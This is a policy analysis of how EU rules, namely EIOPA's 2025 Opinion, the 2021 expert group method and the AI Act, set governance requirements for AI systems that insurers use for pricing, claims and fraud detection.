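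The distinction between a discount and a surcharge is weak because an insurer can present the same prices as either. Suppose two drivers pose the same risk. An insurer could quote both of them €500 and take €80 off for the one who seems likely to leave. It could also quote both €420 and add €80 for the one who seems likely to stay. The drivers pay €420 and €500 either way, yet the compromise permits the discount, within limits, and rejects the surcharge. The renewal rule has a similar weakness. The group accepted the end of an introductory discount as a reason for a higher premium, so a customer's price could rise after the first year even if neither the risk nor the insurer's costs had changed. The British proposal addresses this by tying the renewal price to the price for new customers.

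Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers, later cited the group's divided views on regulation in the industry's defence. Its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on differential pricing* also maintained that there was no evidence of harm from using AI to set premiums. The group was divided, but that does not show that the practice is harmless, and the British findings suggest that optimised pricing can harm customers with or without AI.

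EIOPA's *Resolution of comments table* (2023) collects responses to its statement on differential pricing. One respondent, describing the practices of the French mutual insurer MACIF, raised a more basic objection, that the rules forbid harm to customers without identifying price as a possible source of it. The respondent added that mutual insurers must treat members with the same risk equally, which already prevents "price walking", the gradual raising of premiums at renewal. The respondent meant this as a reason MACIF needed no further rules, but it also shows that an insurer can operate under a stricter rule than the one the expert group could agree on.

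## How EIOPA's 2025 Opinion and the AI Act decide how much governance is due

EU rules and guidance now contain three ways to decide how strictly an insurer should govern an AI system. Solvency II bases governance on the nature, scale and complexity of the firm's operations. The expert group's method and the Opinion that EIOPA issued in August 2025 base it on the harm a particular system could do. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the strictest duties depend on whether the use appears on a list.

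These tests can give different results for the same system, as four imaginary cases illustrate.

| AI system | Size and complexity of the firm | Impact of the use | List in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small insurer's claims system that could ruin a customer by mistake | Lighter governance | Strong safeguards | Not high-risk |
| Large insurer's program for sorting letters | Extensive governance | Few safeguards | Not high-risk |
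| Large insurer's motor pricing model | Extensive governance | Strong safeguards | Not high-risk |
| Small insurer's health pricing model | Lighter governance | Strong safeguards | High-risk |

A test based only on the firm imposes too much governance on the letter sorter and too little on the small insurers' models. A list of uses is quick to apply and hard to manipulate, but it misses any harmful use that legislators left out. Assessing each use can avoid both mistakes if the firm judges honestly.

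### The 2025 Opinion

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) is formally addressed to the national authorities that supervise insurers and intermediaries, although most of it describes what firms should do. It covers AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk, including those used for pricing motor and household insurance, handling claims and detecting fraud.

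EIOPA adopted the AI Act's definition of an AI system. The Commission's guidelines on that definition exclude established methods such as linear and logistic regression. But EIOPA points out that insurance law requires proportionate governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI, which makes the exclusion less important.

The firm first assesses the risk of each system. A simple assessment is enough if the firm can anticipate a minimal impact, but a fuller one is needed if the impact is likely to be greater. The firm then chooses a proportionate set of measures covering fairness, data, records, explainability, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Supervisors should expect firms to do very little for systems with minimal impact.

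EIOPA did not keep the expert group's third step, reassessment, as a separate step. The nearest equivalents are regular monitoring of results and a suggested record of how the measures address the risks, so a firm could complete the other two steps without judging the risk that remains.

EIOPA also considered writing detailed guidance for individual uses, but chose general guidance instead. *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (EIOPA, 2025), which is a cost-benefit study of the Opinion and not a method for rating AI, explains why. Covering every use would have taken extensive resources and time, and detailed rules could have been expensive for insurers. EIOPA acknowledged that general guidance may be too vague for some uses, so systems could reach the market without sufficient safeguards.

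### What became of the 17 indicators

The table compares the expert group's indicators with the risk factors in the main text of the Opinion.

| 2021 indicator | In the 2025 Opinion |
|---|---|
| Number of consumers affected | Kept |
| Interaction and interests | Partly kept: whether the system is consumer-facing or purely internal |
| Vulnerable consumers | Kept, as part of the number of customers |
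| Human autonomy | Dropped |
| Discrimination | Kept, as an example of harm to the individual |
| Line of business | Kept: compulsory, or important for financial inclusion |
| Business continuity | Kept |
| Finance | Kept |
| Law | Kept |
| Reputation | Kept |
| Evaluation or scoring | Dropped |
| Automated decisions | Kept: how far the system can act autonomously |
| Systematic monitoring | Dropped |
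| Model complexity and combined datasets | Dropped |
| Novelty | Dropped |
| Type and amount of data | Kept: sensitivity and large-scale processing |
| Outsourcing | Moved to a separate passage on suppliers |

The one factor EIOPA added is the need to use certain personal data, such as a customer's age, to underwrite a risk. EIOPA did not explain whether this need makes a system more dangerous or only justifies using the data.

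The 2025 Opinion keeps, at least in part, nine of the ten severity indicators but only two of the seven likelihood indicators. Its main text does not separate severity from likelihood, and it omits the three levels and the matrix. This removes some faults of the 2021 method. For example, a firm no longer counts the same feature on two scales, and a catastrophic but improbable harm is no longer limited to a medium rating. But the factors now indicate little about how likely a system is to fail. A new, opaque model and a simple one with a long record would look much the same if they did the same job for the same customers.

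Dropping human autonomy also leaves a gap. The factor on autonomous action covers how independently the machine acts from staff, so it does not cover a sales tool that steers customers without their noticing.

Annex I of the Opinion reproduces the expert group's list of records, including the advice to keep training data and random seeds "exclusively for high impact applications". A firm must therefore still decide which systems are high-impact, but the main text provides no scale for doing so. The firm may use the 2021 indicators, which the annex offers as examples "for illustrative purposes only".

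### The insurer's size or the system's impact

EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025), the draft published in February, based the choice of safeguards on the "nature, scale, and complexity of the AI use case". This wording applied Solvency II's test for a whole firm to a single system. In its response, *EIOPA Consultation* (2025), the Actuarial Association of Europe asked what proportionality should be measured against. Its example was a small insurer whose claims system could materially affect policyholders' lives. Proportionality would depend on the insurer's size under Solvency II, but on the risk of harm to individuals under EIOPA's earlier work on digital ethics.

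EIOPA largely favoured impact. In the final text, the firm bases its measures on the impact assessment. EIOPA also removed the phrase about nature, scale and complexity from its passages on internal controls and on accuracy and security, and added the number of customers to the risk factors.

The small insurer would therefore consider how many people its claims system affects, how independently the system decides, and whether the insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion. Its size matters only because it probably has fewer customers. Even the number of customers could be a misleading guide to harm, because if the system wrongly refuses to pay for a house that burned down, the family's loss is the same whether the insurer has three thousand customers or three million.

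The Opinion is somewhat ambiguous about whether a firm's size affects how much governance is due. Its section on proportionality still opens with Solvency II's rule about the firm, and its annex leaves each firm to adapt its governance to its business model. DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025), a law firm's summary of EIOPA's reply to the consultation, reports that EIOPA wanted to limit the burden on small businesses as well as on low-risk systems. Yet the Opinion contains no separate concession for small firms. The most sensible reading is that a small insurer may organise its governance more simply, for instance by outsourcing some oversight functions, but must check a dangerous system as carefully as a large insurer would.

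In October 2025, a working group of the Actuarial Association of Europe returned to the subject in its *AAE Note on EIOPA’s Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), which is not an agreed position of the association. The group called the firm's characteristics and the effect on customers "complementary dimensions". It did not explain which should prevail if they conflict, although the association's own example had been such a conflict.

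### Insurance Europe's objections

Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, supported EIOPA's aim of clarifying existing law but objected to its approach. In its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025), the federation complained that the scope was unclear because the draft excluded high-risk systems but listed records for "high-risk AI use cases". EIOPA changed this phrase to "higher risk uses" and said that firms "could", rather than "should", keep the records. According to DLA Piper, EIOPA also explained that "high-risk" has its own legal meaning in the AI Act. An insurer may therefore rate a system as high risk in its own assessment without bringing it under the Act's high-risk rules.

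On proportionality, the federation wanted EIOPA to distinguish customer-facing systems from internal ones, companies that build AI from companies that use it, and generative AI from older machine learning. EIOPA added the first distinction to its risk factors. It kept insurers responsible for systems they buy. If a supplier's intellectual property rights prevent full access, insurers can compensate with contract terms, external audits and their own tests. EIOPA created no separate category for generative AI.

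Insurance Europe also argued that any system affecting customers could discriminate, so a risk factor based on potential discrimination would make all such systems high-risk. That would follow only if the possibility of discrimination alone determined the rating. The expert group had avoided this problem by describing high, medium and low levels of the risk, but EIOPA left those descriptions out of its main text, so the objection is stronger than it would have been in 2021.

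The strongest complaint was about legal coherence. Solvency II ties governance to the firm's operations, while the Insurance Distribution Directive, which governs the sale of insurance, ties product approval to the nature of the product. Insurance Europe wanted EIOPA to identify the legal basis of every expectation and to delete any without one, or at least mark them as suggestions. According to DLA Piper, EIOPA answered that it was not extending any of these laws, but that principles such as fairness and human oversight must apply proportionately even to operators outside them. That seems to create a new requirement for those operators.

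### From voluntary method to supervisory expectation

Insurance Europe also feared that supervisors would treat every "should" in the text as an obligation. EIOPA replied that this was its usual wording for guidance and did not bind anyone. That is legally correct but understates the practical change. Before the Opinion, an insurer could ignore the expert group's method without giving a reason. Now its supervisor can ask how it assessed a system, and an insurer with no answer will struggle to show that it has the effective governance Solvency II requires. If the supervisor took action, it would be for a breach of Solvency II, not of the Opinion.

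ICISA, a trade body for credit and surety insurers, advises insurers to read the Opinion carefully because it will probably influence what supervisors expect (*Understanding the Implications of Europe’s Latest AI Regulatory Guidance for Credit Insurance*).

EIOPA expects firms to carry out an assessment and act on it, but not necessarily to use the 17 indicators. National supervisors also have some freedom. They must tell EIOPA whether they comply with its formal guidelines, but not whether they comply with an opinion, so practice may differ between countries. EIOPA plans to examine their practice in August 2027, two years after the Opinion's publication.

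### The AI Act's list

The AI Act classifies AI systems used for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, regardless of the insurer's size or number of customers. Under Article 6(3), a provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, as models that set individual premiums usually do.

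Under Article 27 of the Act as adopted in 2024, an insurer must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses such a system. The insurer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The insurer must then notify the responsible authority of the results.

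Unlike the expert group's assessment, this one does not set the level of safeguards. The system is already high-risk, so the insurer must meet the Act's other duties even if the result is reassuring. The assessment also covers only harm to people, not to the insurer's finances.

The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The EU delayed them partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. The bodies published one of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026.

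EIOPA left high-risk systems out of the Opinion to avoid overlap with the AI Act, but the postponement means there will be little overlap to avoid until December 2027. Until then, supervisors have more specific guidance on motor pricing models than on health pricing models, even though legislators considered health pricing riskier. Insurance and data protection law still apply to both, and a supervisor could reasonably use the Opinion's approach for health pricing.

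### A motor pricing model

The practical difference between the regimes is clearest for the motor pricing model described earlier. The expert group's matrix rates it as high risk, but the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes neither motor nor household insurance. The group argued in EIOPA (2021) that people without motor insurance may lose the mobility they need for work, and that household insurance protects families, especially indebted ones, against losing their property.

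The motor insurer therefore does not have to carry out an Article 27 assessment. In August 2025, EIOPA described the Act's remaining requirements for such systems as limited: staff training in AI, voluntary codes of conduct, and some transparency rules, such as telling customers when they are interacting with AI.

Most of the governance has to come from insurance law, as EIOPA interprets it. The model also has a high impact under the Opinion's factors, so supervisors should have strict expectations. The insurer should be able to explain the whole model to supervisors and, on request, tell customers in simple language how the model influenced their premium. It should also make reasonable efforts to remove variables that stand in for protected characteristics. EIOPA repeats a Commission example about sex, in which an insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men on average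 drive more powerful cars, but may not base a motor premium on the driver's height or weight.

Part of this analysis could change if the insurer used a different modelling technique. Many insurers price with generalised linear models, a family of statistical formulas in which each factor, such as age or type of car, has a fixed effect. Linear and logistic regression belong to this family, but the Commission's guidelines do not name the family as a whole, and the actuaries' working group was still asking for clarification in October 2025. If the insurer's model is not AI, it falls outside the Opinion, but the insurer must still govern it under Solvency II.

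The AI Act's list of high-risk uses also draws distinctions that are hard to justify by impact. It includes a model that prices a minor supplementary health policy for a few thousand people, but not one that prices compulsory cover for millions of drivers. In health insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing but not claims handling, so a system used to reject claims for operations could fall under the Opinion instead. The Commission cannot propose an exception for a single firm, but Article 7 allows it to add uses to the list, which could include motor pricing.

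### Use of the 2021 assessment

EIOPA reused the expert group's work in Annex I, whose indicators, records and fairness metrics all come from the 2021 report. This does not show that any insurer has used the indicators to rate a system, or that any national supervisor has asked for such a rating.

Such use could also be hard to recognise because EIOPA allows firms to build their approach to AI into existing risk management, where an assessment derived from the 2021 method might have another name. Similar practices can have other origins. The Actuarial Association of Europe pointed out that the German supervisor, BaFin, published its own principles for algorithms in June 2021, the same month as the expert group's report. EIOPA could learn more in its 2027 review if it asks supervisors which methods insurers use.
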